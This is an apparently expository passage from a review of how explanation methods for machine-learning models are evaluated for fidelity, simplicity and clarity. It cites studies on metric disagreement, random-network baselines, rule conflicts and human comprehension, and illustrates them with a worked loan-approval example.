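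Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, gave each family of explanation methods its own reference. They trained a small neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that weather researchers use as a standard example of chaos. They used the equations to calculate one reference for methods that measure sensitivity to small changes in the inputs, and others for methods that divide the output among the inputs, depending on how the method sets its baseline. They concluded that the families measure different things and do not approximate a single true explanation.

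These references describe the physical system, not the network, so a mismatch between them and the network's explanations is hard to interpret. The network's forecasts accounted for 99.99% of the variation in the outcomes (R² = 0.9999), yet its explanations could differ most from the references in the states where it forecast best. Higgs and colleagues take this as a sign that a network can forecast well without having learned the physics. If so, the explanations should differ from the references. Tests on artificial data have the same weakness whenever the tester trains a model on the data and assumes that the model learned the intended rule.

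Answers supplied by people are even less reliable. In the Pointing Game, a common metric for images, people draw a box around the object, and an attribution scores a point if its highest-ranked pixel lies inside the box. Wang and Wang tried it on a model that recognises handwritten digits by adding up weighted pixels, so each pixel's exact contribution was known. These exact contributions scored 100%. Wang and Wang then gave the top left pixel a large weight, equal for all ten digits. This raised every digit's score by the same amount, so the model's answers did not change and its accuracy stayed at 79.51%. But the top left pixel now had the largest exact contribution, and the Pointing Game score fell to 0.

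The attribution accurately described the model both times, so the metric measured plausibility rather than fidelity. Dembinsky and colleagues note that people who see a surprising explanation cannot tell whether the method or the model is at fault. The explanation is penalized either way, even though an engineer would want it to reveal that a model relies on the corner of the image.

### Why completeness is harder to score

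A tester can check soundness one claim at a time. For example, a single exception disproves the claim that the bank refuses anyone with a missed payment. To score completeness, the tester has to decide which outputs a reader should be able to work out from the explanation, for which inputs, and by what method. Attributions don't specify the method.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns the attributions into a predictor and uses R² to measure how well it reproduces the task model's outputs on new cases. A second figure indicates how closely any sum of separate contributions could match the model. If the first figure is low and the second is high, the explanation is poor. If both are low, no attribution could have described the model well, because the model doesn't work by addition.

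A simple version of this idea clearly separates the two loan attributions. Suppose a reader treats the values in each attribution as fixed points and adds them up for each of the eight applicants. The Shapley values predict the scores with an R² of 0.95, and the removal values with an R² of 0.73. The best possible formula of this kind, 5I + 3S − 3M − 0.5, reaches 0.98, so the Shapley values are almost as complete as an attribution of this model can be. The interaction accounts for the remaining variation.

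This reader still gets every decision right with the Shapley values, but only six of the eight with the removal values. One of the two errors is the refused applicant, whose removal values add up to 7. The bank requires 6, so the reader expects it to grant the loan, even though each removal value is accurate about the effect of removing one feature.

Example-based explanations are even harder to score. The loan counterfactual states the outcome for two of the eight applicants, the real one and the same person without a missed payment. Its completeness is 25% if only the stated outcomes count, but readers also generalise from examples, some further than others. A score would therefore have to include a model of the reader, which would remove the main advantage of fidelity metrics.

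### How far the metrics agree

The choice of fidelity metric would matter less in practice if different metrics usually ranked explanation methods in the same order. *DocXEval* (2026) examined this for models that interpret documents. It ranked explanation methods by each metric across all its datasets, models and settings, and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

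Five metrics, including faithfulness correlation and a deletion-type score called AOPC, correlated strongly with one another. Sensitivity-n correlated moderately with the others, at around 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity did not correlate with any of them.

Part of the reason may be that infidelity depends on scale. Doubling the applicant's Shapley values to 10, 6 and −6 leaves the deletion curve and the faithfulness correlation unchanged, but raises infidelity for single removals from 0.67 to 9.67. Many attribution methods produce numbers that are meant only as a ranking, but infidelity also penalises errors in their size.

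*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* compared its own metric with older ones on the same explanations. Within a single combination of dataset, model and data split, where a developer would choose between methods, the new metric's rankings correlated at 0.452 with those from the faithfulness correlation metric and at 0.433 with those from infidelity. With correlations this low, two metrics could easily rank different methods first. Metrics for written explanations do not seem to agree more closely. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two of them gave opposite results on 48% of cases in one dataset, averaged over four language models.

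*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the same disagreement in 2020 work by Tomsett and colleagues, where the method that one metric ranked highest was often the one that another ranked lowest. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) attributes conflicting results between studies to inconsistent baselines, datasets and thresholds for removing pixels. Standard settings would surely help, but they wouldn't remove all the disagreement, because the loan metrics give conflicting results even when the baseline and the applicant are the same.

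Strong agreement between metrics is also not good evidence that they are right. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that metrics which remove pixels step by step tended to agree with those that correlate attributions with outputs. Metrics designed to correct the flaws of these two groups gave noticeably different rankings. Metrics that all remove features and record the output will share any error that comes from unrealistic inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent metrics.

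*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) warns that some metrics mainly measure how similar an explanation method is to the metric itself. The removal values in the loan example are an extreme case. Their infidelity for single removals was exactly 0 because the metric repeated the calculation that had produced them.

### Convincing explanations of untrained networks

A different kind of check starts from a model that has nothing to explain. In a parameter randomization test, the tester replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers and explains the same input again. The version in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses the average Spearman correlation between the two attributions:

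similarity = average over inputs of the rank correlation between attributions(trained network) and attributions(randomized network)

An explanation that hardly changes when a network's parameters are randomized cannot depend much on what the network learned, so high similarity between the explanations before and after is a bad sign. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomized a network and found that some heatmaps still looked plausible. A method that only traces the edges of objects would produce such heatmaps. Passing the test doesn't show that a method is good, because a method that generated meaningless numbers from the parameters would also pass.

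*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this concern beyond heatmaps. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found apparently significant brain activity because they had deliberately left out a standard statistical correction. The paper gathers similar results from AI research. For example, researchers have found apparently meaningful concepts and circuits (small parts of a network that seem to carry out a task) in networks with random parameters.

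Its proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical finding and test it against random networks. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomized copies, and scores how well each explanation fits its own network. The p-value is then

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that score at least as well as the trained one) ÷ (B + 1)

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The copies require no training, so the test is practical even for large models.

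The paper applies the test to probes, simple classifiers trained to read some property from a network's internal activity. In the first experiment, probes used the activity in each layer of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing for every layer. But the same probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT also did well, and no layer of the trained model was significantly better than the copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only the middle layers passed the test.

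BERT can still have information about sentiment or grammar, but much of it is in the words themselves and survives a pass through random layers. A probe can therefore find it even if the layers were never trained. If we compare the probe with guessing, we count information that was already in the input as something the network learned.

A third experiment had a more positive result. Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Pythia-160m, a small language model, as it processed their names. This time the random copies kept the model's trained word representations and randomized only the later layers. The word representations alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers improved slightly on the word representations, and by the end of the network they were clearly better than the random ones. So the model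 had learned something about geography beyond what its word representations contained, though far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

According to the paper, many of the improvements so far, such as limiting how complex a probe may be, are themselves statistical controls that researchers introduced one at a time. This is its reply to the possible objection that these faults belong to particular methods and that better methods will remove them. The paper exempts exploratory work and studies of what people understand.

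Beating random networks is still a weak test, because several incompatible explanations can pass it. The paper's example is a tiny network that copies its input along two pathways and outputs 1 if either is active, much like the bank that accepts a payslip or a tax return. An explanation that mentions only one pathway reproduces every output, whichever pathway it mentions. Preferring the shorter explanation doesn't help choose between the two, because they are the same length.

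A researcher can distinguish the explanations by switching on one pathway while the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the explanation that omits that pathway predicts 0. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits the evidence, not just the one their method happened to return.

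## Measuring how simple an explanation is

Parsimony is the easiest property to score because the tester can usually count the parts of the explanation without using the task model. Testing fidelity requires running the model, often thousands of times, and deciding what the explanation claims. The harder questions about parsimony are which parts to count and whether people understand an explanation better when it has fewer of them.

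### Counting rules, features and examples

For rule sets, Lakkaraju and Caruana count the rules, the conditions in the longest rule and the conditions in total. The loan policy shows how a description can be simpler by one of these counts and more complex by another. Both descriptions below reproduce all eight decisions, if every applicant they don't mention gets the opposite decision.

| Description of the policy | Rules | Longest rule | Total conditions |
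|---|---|---|---|
| Approve people with steady income, savings and no missed payment | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Refuse people without steady income; refuse people without savings; refuse people with a missed payment | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The approval rule is simpler by the first count, the refusal rules are simpler by the second, and the third is a tie.

The usual measure of a decision tree's simplicity is its depth, the largest number of questions needed to reach a decision. A tree with questions about income, then savings, then missed payments has a depth of three. But half of the possible applicants are refused after one question, and the average number of questions per applicant is 1.75.

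For attributions, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, count the features with a non-zero value. This treats a tiny contribution the same as a huge one, so many researchers measure how concentrated the values are instead. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) does this with entropy:

shareᵢ = |attribution of feature i| ÷ sum of all |attributions|

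complexity = −Σ shareᵢ × ln(shareᵢ)

The result is 0 if one feature has all the weight, and the natural logarithm of the number of features if they all have equal weight. The refused applicant's Shapley values of +5, +3 and −3 give shares of 5/11, 3/11 and 3/11. Their complexity is 1.07, close to the maximum for three features, which is ln 3, or about 1.10. With the approved applicant as the baseline, the Shapley values are 0, 0 and −3, which have a complexity of 0. The applicant, the model and the method are the same in both cases, so a developer could get a perfect score just by changing the baseline.

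*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) still uses this measure. The maximum score grows with the number of features, so scores from different datasets are not directly comparable. *BEExAI* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, rescales the scores to between 0 and 1. It also reports the Gini index, another measure of concentration.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also propose effective complexity, the number of top-ranked features someone must know to be fairly sure of the output. To measure it, a tester holds the top k features at their real values, lets the others vary, and finds the smallest k that keeps the expected error below a chosen tolerance.

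The applicant's removal values rank income first, savings second and the missed payment last. In this example, any feature that varies is equally likely to be yes or no, an error is a changed decision, and the tolerance is 10%. With only income fixed, one of the four possible applicants gets a loan, so the error is 25%. With savings fixed as well, one of two gets a loan, so the error is 50%. Only fixing all three features brings the error below 10%, so the effective complexity is 3.

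However, a missed payment guarantees a refusal by itself, so an attribution that ranked it first would have an effective complexity of 1. A high value can therefore mean that the explanation ranks the features badly, even if the decision doesn't depend on many of them. Unlike the metrics described so far, effective complexity also requires access to the task model. *DocXEval* reports it alongside entropy and the share of features with a non-negligible attribution.

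For example-based explanations, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez count the examples. They compared three methods that each chose six typical images for every handwritten digit, so all three were equally simple by this measure. But a reader would learn different rules from them. The fours chosen by one method suggested that a 4 always has an open top, while the other methods included fours with closed tops.

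### Comparing different kinds of model

Ten rules and ten attributions may not be equally simple, so some researchers have looked for measures that apply to any model. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) counts the operations a computer performs to get from an input to an output. In its example, a decision tree takes 17 operations to reach an answer five levels down and 32 to reach one ten levels down, which is three operations per question plus two at the end. By this count, the loan tree takes 5 operations for someone without steady income and 11 for the refused applicant, who has to answer all three questions.

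Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019), in *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, ignore how the model computes its output and look only at how the output responds to the input. They use three measures:

- The number of features is how many features can change the output.
- Main effect complexity is the average number of parameters needed to approximate each feature's separate effect with straight lines. It gives more weight to features with larger effects, and equals 1 if every effect is a single straight line.
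- Interaction strength is the share of the variation in the output that the features' separate effects cannot account for when added together.

The loan score uses three features and has a main effect complexity of 1. Its interaction strength is only 0.02, because adding up separate effects accounts for 98% of the variation. But if the output is the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal), the interaction strength rises to 0.57, because approval requires all three conditions and a sum of separate effects reproduces this badly. The three-condition rule is therefore far more complex than the formula by this measure, although most people would find the rule easier.

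Molnar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that short decision trees can score as complex. Interaction strength is well suited to their main aim, which was to predict when post-hoc explanations will be reliable. If a feature raises the output for some people and lowers it for others, a chart of its average effect will be wrong for many of them.

*Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) uses simpler counts: features, interactions between features, and features whose effect changes direction. The loan score has three features and one interaction, and none of its features has an effect that changes direction.

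### Reading time and new concepts

None of these measures involves a reader. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which kinds of complexity slow people down. They wrote rule sets about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to choose a suitable recommendation, check one, or work out whether a change in the alien's situation would affect the answer.

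The rule sets varied in the number of lines (2, 5 or 10), the length of each line's conclusion, and how often conditions were repeated. They also varied in the number of new concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that recur in the rules. Some rule sets gave each concept a name and a definition, while others spelled out its conditions wherever it occurred. The table shows how each change affected the average time taken to answer correctly.

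| Change to the rule set | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.0 s | +1.2 s |
| One more term in each conclusion | +1.6 s | +2.4 s |
| One more new concept | +5.9 s | +6.0 s |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −7.9 s | −13.0 s |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +0.9 s | +1.9 s |

New concepts had a statistically significant effect in both settings, length in only one, and repetition in neither. A new concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines, so a metric that counts only lines would miss the largest effect. Naming the concepts also slowed people down, even though it made the individual rules shorter. For example, the bank could define "sound finances" as steady income plus savings, then approve anyone with sound finances and no missed payment. The rule now has two conditions instead of three, but the reader has to look up a definition.

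None of the changes significantly affected accuracy. One likely reason is that Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. Another is that they analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, excluding most of the others for failing the practice questions. The experiment is good evidence that complexity slows down people who can follow the rules, but it doesn't show how often other readers would make mistakes.

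### Accuracy and operation counts

Slack and colleagues did find that people's accuracy differed between kinds of model. They recruited 1,000 people and analysed data from 930. The participants worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a small neural network. They calculated the output for one input by hand, then judged what it would be for a slightly different input without repeating the whole calculation. Guessing would have been right half the time on each task.

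| Model | First output correct | Changed output correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Participants took longer as the number of operations rose. Their accuracy clearly fell with the count among decision trees, but showed no clear trend among logistic regressions or among neural networks. Those two kinds of model also had no operation counts in common, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the count from that of the kind of model. Slack and colleagues suggest that people struggle beyond about 100 operations, but only neural networks were that large. The count seems useful for comparing two decision trees, but largely unproven for comparing a tree with another kind of model.

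Even for decision trees, the best measure of simplicity may vary. Slack and colleagues describe another study by Lage's group, which involved people in the search for understandable trees. The search favoured trees with fewer nodes on some datasets and trees with shorter average paths on others.

### Simple models and unnoticed mistakes

A person can predict a model's output and still use the model badly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this, in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and only some participants saw its weights. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predictions, so any differences between groups came from how the researchers presented the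 model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model predicted its output best. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, even worse than people who saw no weights. Having fewer features helped a great deal when people could see the weights.

But this better understanding did not improve decisions. People who saw the two-feature model with its weights followed their model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights. On ordinary apartments, both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied their model's predictions.

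The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had the same result.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. This suggested that the weights had distracted people from the apartment. In the fourth, with 800 people, the difference returned, but it disappeared when people were warned that the apartment was unusual.

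The number of features did not strongly affect whether people noticed the mistakes, and the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model. An explanation can therefore be as short as two weights and still draw attention away from the case, an effect that no parsimony metric would detect.

Newer studies are also mixed. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) examined increasingly detailed explanations in breast cancer care and concluded that concise, visually clear and relevant ones had the most potential to reduce mental effort. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, people understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones, although counterfactuals tend to do well on counts of an explanation's parts because they mention only what would have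 to change. *CoAX* (2026) simulated readers with a computer model of human reasoning and found no consistent relationship between how well they performed and how many features they attended to. This result still needs to be tested on people.

### Simplicity against fidelity

Shortening an explanation usually means leaving out something true about the model. For the loan score, the best formula based on income alone explains 57% of the variation. Adding savings raises this to 77%, then adding the missed payment raises it to 98%, and adding the interaction raises it to 100%. The last term adds so little that many readers would happily do without it.

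The trade-off between an explanation's length and its agreement with the model depends on which output the explanation has to reproduce. If it has to reproduce decisions, the rule "refuse everyone" has no conditions and agrees with the model on 87.5% of applicants. The rule "approve people with steady income and savings" has two conditions and agrees equally often, because it wrongly approves the applicant with a missed payment. A chart of agreement against length would show no benefit from the two conditions, although an applicant would learn much more from the second rule.

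Lakkaraju and Caruana measured the trade-off for a neural network that diagnosed depression from the records of about 33,000 people. Their method, BETA, agreed with the network on about 85% of cases using an average of 10 conditions per rule, while the other rule-based methods needed at least 20. BETA divides people into groups and gives each group its own rules, which makes better use of the same number of conditions. So some of the apparent trade-off came from inefficient methods.

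They also asked 33 people questions about the network's behaviour. With BETA's rules, people answered 94.5% of them correctly in an average of 160 seconds per question, compared with 89.2% in 231 seconds and 83.7% in 369 seconds for two other methods. In a further test with 11 people, BETA grouped the rules by the features each question was about, and accuracy rose to 98.3% while the time fell to 78 seconds. The samples are small, but the results suggest that organising an explanation around the reader's question can help as much as shortening it.

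BETA chooses its rules by maximising a weighted sum of scores for fidelity, coverage, few conditions and little overlap, within limits on the number and length of the rules. The user has to set the limits and can also set the weights. Finding the best set of rules would take too much computation, so BETA uses an approximate search, which is guaranteed to reach at least about a fifth of the best possible score. Even an exact search could not determine how much fidelity to give up for simplicity, because the weights and limits set that trade-off in advance.

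A shorter explanation may not be easier to learn from. Lage and colleagues cite an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues on a recommendation system, in which completeness was important for forming an accurate picture of how the system worked. They also cite two studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret.

With a readable task model, fidelity is guaranteed, but simplifying the model makes its predictions less accurate. Molnar and colleagues searched for models that predict the quality of white wines on a scale from 0 to 10. The most accurate was off by 0.41 points on average, but it used all 11 features and had an interaction strength of 0.64. A decision tree with four features and an interaction strength of 0.2 was off by 0.59, a difference that someone choosing a wine might well accept.

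### Short explanations in unfamiliar terms

Markus and colleagues marked parsimony as satisfied for attributions and examples because these contain a limited amount of information. That claim is doubtful for large inputs. Molnar and colleagues used a superconductor dataset with 81 features, and several of their models used all 81, so a full attribution would list 81 numbers.

Markus and colleagues also required that the reader understand the feature or example itself, which counting features does not test. For instance, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez explained a model that identifies which of 12 copyists wrote a passage of a medieval Bible. Its ten features include "modular ratio" and "exploitation". An explanation that used only these two would score very well on parsimony, but few people outside manuscript studies would understand it.

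Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez measure the features themselves using mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Replacing the exact measurements with ranges cut the features' mutual information with the original data from 8.80 to 0.92, but with the model's output only from 0.49 to 0.41. By this metric, the features became much simpler and lost little fidelity. But knowing that "exploitation" lies between 0.33 and 0.71 doesn't help a reader who doesn't know what "exploitation" means.

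Familiarity can also make a long explanation easier. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA, but only for people who already know the abbreviations. The concepts in their experiment were new to everyone, which may be why naming them didn't help. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether familiar concepts would have a different effect. A loan officer who uses the term "sound finances" every day might find the two-condition rule easier than the three-condition one, while an applicant might find it harder.

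In the 2025 study of loan decisions, one participant found the explanation helpful only after understanding all the attributes. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg (2026) considers how understandable the features are when choosing which ones the explanation will use. In the evaluation, Rossberg asks readers whether they needed outside help, such as a book, an internet search or another person, to understand the explanation. The answer depends on what the reader already knows, so it can't be computed from the explanation alone.

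## Why clarity has no general measure

By clarity, most people partly mean that a reader can follow an explanation without outside help. Markus and colleagues leave this out of their definition, which requires only a single rationale that is similar for similar cases. An explanation can meet both conditions without anyone understanding it. Markus and colleagues argue that definitions based on the user leave "understandable" undefined, so they split interpretability into properties that researchers can check one at a time.

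Calling an explanation clear can therefore mean that it gives one rationale, that it treats similar cases alike, or that its reader understands it (here called comprehension). An explanation can be clear in one of these senses but not in another.

### A single rationale

Lakkaraju and Caruana score a set of rules on a chosen set of cases, using three counts:

overlap = sum, over all pairs of rules, of the number of cases that satisfy both rules

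cover = number of cases that satisfy at least one rule

disagreement = sum, over all rules, of the number of cases that satisfy the rule but get a different output from the task model

Their printed formula for overlap goes through each pair in both orders, which doubles every value. The figures below count each pair once.

Suppose the bank explains its loan model with two rules, "approve people with steady income and savings" and "refuse people with a missed payment", and tests them on one applicant of each of the eight types. The rules cover five applicants and contradict each other on one, who has steady income, savings and a missed payment. The model refuses this applicant, so the first rule disagrees with it here. The rules don't disagree with the model on any other applicant.

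The level of agreement would not show any of this. When no rule covers a case, Lakkaraju and Caruana's method assigns the task model's most common output for such cases, which here is refusal. When rules clash, it applies the one that matches the model more often, which here is the missed-payment rule. The two rules then reproduce all eight decisions, although they give one applicant contradictory reasons and three applicants none.

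Adding "and no missed payment" to the approval rule removes both the clash and the disagreement, but makes the rule one condition longer. The table compares these two versions with the three refusal rules from earlier and with the decision tree that checks income, then savings, then missed payments. Each path through the tree from the first check to a decision counts as a rule.

| Explanation | Overlap | Applicants with contradictory rules | Cover | Disagreement | Conditions |
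|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rules that clash | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| The same, with "no missed payment" added | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Three refusal rules | 6 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Decision tree | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 9 |

The three refusal rules have by far the worst overlap, yet everything an applicant would learn from them is true. The clashing pair gives one applicant two incompatible explanations but scores only 1. The overlap score counts a second reason for the same decision as no better than a reason for the opposite decision.

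*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) calls an overlap between two rules positive if both give the same output and negative if the outputs differ. To find conflicts, it uses a logic program instead of counting people in a dataset. The program checks whether any possible input could satisfy both rules, after excluding impossible combinations such as an unemployed person with a high salary. This finds conflicts that have not come up yet. If none of the bank's past customers had combined steady income, savings and a missed payment, a count based on those customers would have shown no overlap before this applicant applied.

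Conflicts were common. Among pairs of rules with different outputs, about 50% conflicted in rule sets learned with Orange, a widely used toolkit, and 99% conflicted in those learned with Boomer, another toolkit. Boomer's high figure is less of a concern because it deliberately combines many conflicting rules to make accurate predictions, but it would be a mistake to read any one of those rules as the reason for a decision.

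Siala and colleagues also tested Anchors, a method that explains a single output with a rule meant to be sufficient for it. They generated rules for three datasets and four kinds of model. Between 0.25% and 9.38% of the pairs of rules for different outputs conflicted. The highest figure came from data on real loans, where 50 rules explaining a logistic regression included 54 conflicting pairs. A borrower who fits both rules in such a pair meets a supposedly sufficient condition for each of two opposite predictions.

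This count partly fills a gap, because Anchors explanations are local and model-based, a class for which Markus and colleagues found no metric of clarity. It also partly tests soundness. A model gives each input only one output, so when two rules conflict on an input, at least one must be wrong about the model. The count finds such errors without running the model, but it works only for explanations with explicit conditions, not for a heatmap or a pair of typical customers.

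### When one rationale is too few

The decision tree has perfect scores for overlap, cover and disagreement, but it uses extra conditions. Its rule for the refused applicant is that the bank refuses people who have steady income, savings and a missed payment, although the missed payment alone would have been enough. Siala and colleagues call a condition redundant if removing it from its rule leaves the outputs of the whole set unchanged. By this test, three of the tree's nine conditions are redundant. In classification trees that they trained with scikit-learn, another common toolkit, the share of conditions made redundant only by the tree's other rules also averaged about a third, compared with about 10% in trees from software that searches for an optimal tree.

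The tree can also leave out an important reason. An applicant with steady income, no savings and a missed payment gets the rationale "steady income but no savings". If the applicant builds up savings and reapplies, the bank will still refuse because of the missed payment. The three overlapping rules would have shown both problems. Some decisions have several sufficient reasons, and an explanation that gives only one of them is less useful than an ambiguity score suggests.

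The limited evidence from readers also gives little support to overlap as a measure of clarity. Lakkaraju and Caruana's test with 33 people included decision lists, in which each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. Decision lists have zero overlap and full cover by design, while the rules from the other two methods had an overlap of 1–2% and a cover of 95–98%. Yet the people who read decision lists were the slowest and least accurate of the three groups. Lakkaraju and Caruana point out that to understand one rule in a list, a reader must keep track of all the rules before it. The explanations also differed in other ways, so the test can't isolate the effect of overlap, but it does show that a perfect score did not guarantee that people could use the rules.

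### Similar explanations for similar cases

Researchers usually test the other half of the definition by changing an input slightly and measuring how much the explanation changes. Dembinsky and colleagues trace a classic version, local Lipschitz stability, to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. In words, the score for a case x is

instability(x) = largest value, over nearby cases x′, of (difference between the explanations of x and x′) ÷ (difference between x and x′)

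A low value is good. The loan features are yes/no, so they can't change slightly, but suppose the bank counts income as steady from £20,000 a year. Two applicants both have savings and a missed payment, but one earns £19,999 and the other £20,001. The Shapley values for income, savings and missed payment are 0, 2 and −3 for the first applicant, and 5, 3 and −3 for the second. The values change by a total of 6 for a difference of £2, which is a ratio of 3 per pound, or 3,000 per thousand pounds. If the incomes were a penny apart on either side of the threshold, the ratio would be 600 per pound, and it grows without limit as the gap shrinks.

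But the explanations should change sharply here, because the score jumps from −1 to 5. Markus and colleagues require similar explanations only where the model's responses are also nearly identical. Whether that requirement applies to this pair depends on whether the response is the score or the decision. A metric that compares scores would exclude the pair because the scores differ, while one that compares decisions would penalise the accurate explanation because both decisions are refusals. Dembinsky and colleagues found both kinds of metric.

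In other cases the allowance doesn't help. A second bank might judge applicants under 25 by their savings and everyone else by their income. Two people aged 24 and 25, each with ample savings and income, both get a loan with the same score. Their inputs and outputs are nearly identical, but the model relied on savings for one and on income for the other. Any accurate explanation has to change at 25, and a continuity metric will penalize that change.

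The easiest way to achieve perfect stability is to give every applicant the same explanation. If the first bank told everyone "income mattered most", the instability would be exactly zero, even though income contributed nothing to the credit scores of the four types of applicant without steady income. Dembinsky and colleagues make the same point with an explanation that names the same concept for every input. Such an explanation is perfectly continuous, consistent and short, but unlikely to be true.

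They also list input contrastivity, a metric that rewards the opposite: the share of inputs or pairs of inputs that receive different explanations. Giving every applicant the explanation "Income mattered most" would score zero, but a bank that gave each applicant a random serial number as an explanation would score 100%. Combining the two metrics would catch both failures, but it wouldn't show which applicants should get similar explanations. That depends on how the model treats them, so it has to be checked against the model.

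Even comparing two explanations is unreliable when they are written in words. Dembinsky and colleagues report that researchers do this with scores borrowed from language processing, such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that two texts share. "You have missed a payment" and "You have never missed a payment" share most of their words but mean opposite things. "You once paid late" shares only one word with the first sentence, but a customer would take the two to mean much the same. Judging whether two written explanations are similar already requires someone, or something, that understands them.

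### Comprehension by the reader

Readability formulas are the oldest attempt to calculate how easy a text is to understand. The best known is the reading-ease score that Rudolf Flesch published in 1948:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, higher scores mean easier text, and anything above 90 counts as very easy. "The bank refused the loan because you once missed a payment" has 11 words and 14 syllables, so it scores 88. "The sum of your weights fell one short of the cut" also has 11 words, but only 11 syllables, so it scores 111. The second sentence fairly describes the refused applicant's result, which was 5 points when the bank requires 6, but few applicants would know what the weights or the cut were.

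The formula doesn't measure meaning. Reversing the word order in either sentence or replacing "payment" with "meeting" wouldn't change the score. The formula can still help a bank notice that its letters have very long sentences, but it can't be used on attributions or heatmaps, which have no sentences.

Rating items avoid these problems by having readers judge their own understanding, for example by rating their agreement with "I understood this explanation" from 1 to 5. The answer reflects everything the reader knows, including what "weights" means, and the same item works for rules, numbers and pictures. However, it measures whether people feel they have understood, which may differ from whether they have. Someone who takes the loan attributions as fixed points may feel sure of understanding them and still get half the scores wrong.

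An average rating can hide differences in how well groups understood an explanation. If loan officers rate it 5 and applicants rate it 1, a sample with equal numbers of each averages 3, which describes neither group. A low rating also doesn't show what to fix, since the cause could be an unfamiliar term, a contradiction or disappointment at being refused a loan. Experiments are needed to determine how far to trust ratings, whether from people or from language models.

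*A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues, 2021) examined such measures against the needs of the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal. It looked for a metric that suits the different people who need explanations and gives reproducible results. Questionnaires on satisfaction and on how well people grasp causes did well at suiting different people, but were expensive and hard to reproduce. Formulas such as the rule counts could be reproducible, but did not adapt to what different people need to know.

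One metric in their survey came close to meeting both requirements. It scores written text by how well the text answers questions about the relevant aspects of a subject, and it needs no human participants. Sovrano and Vitali, two of the survey's authors, designed it. The metric works only on explanations that can be put into words, and someone has to decide which aspects and questions are relevant, which depends on what the reader needs.

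### What each kind of metric needs

The trouble with comprehension becomes easier to see if we list what a tester must have in hand to calculate each score.

| Score | Explanation | Test cases | Task model | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimony, by counting parts | yes | no | no | no |
| Rule overlap and cover | yes | yes | no | no |
| Continuity | yes, for several cases | yes | yes | no |
| Fidelity | yes | yes | yes | no |
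| Comprehension | yes | depends on the test | depends on the test | yes |

A few parsimony metrics, such as effective complexity, also use the model. But no score in the first four rows measures whether an applicant knows what "sound finances" means.

A score calculated only from the explanation, the cases and the model is the same for every reader. But a loan officer may understand the rule about "sound finances" at once while an applicant does not, so a single score cannot accurately measure how clear the rule is to both of them. More data about the model or a better measure of distance would not help, because the missing information is about the reader.

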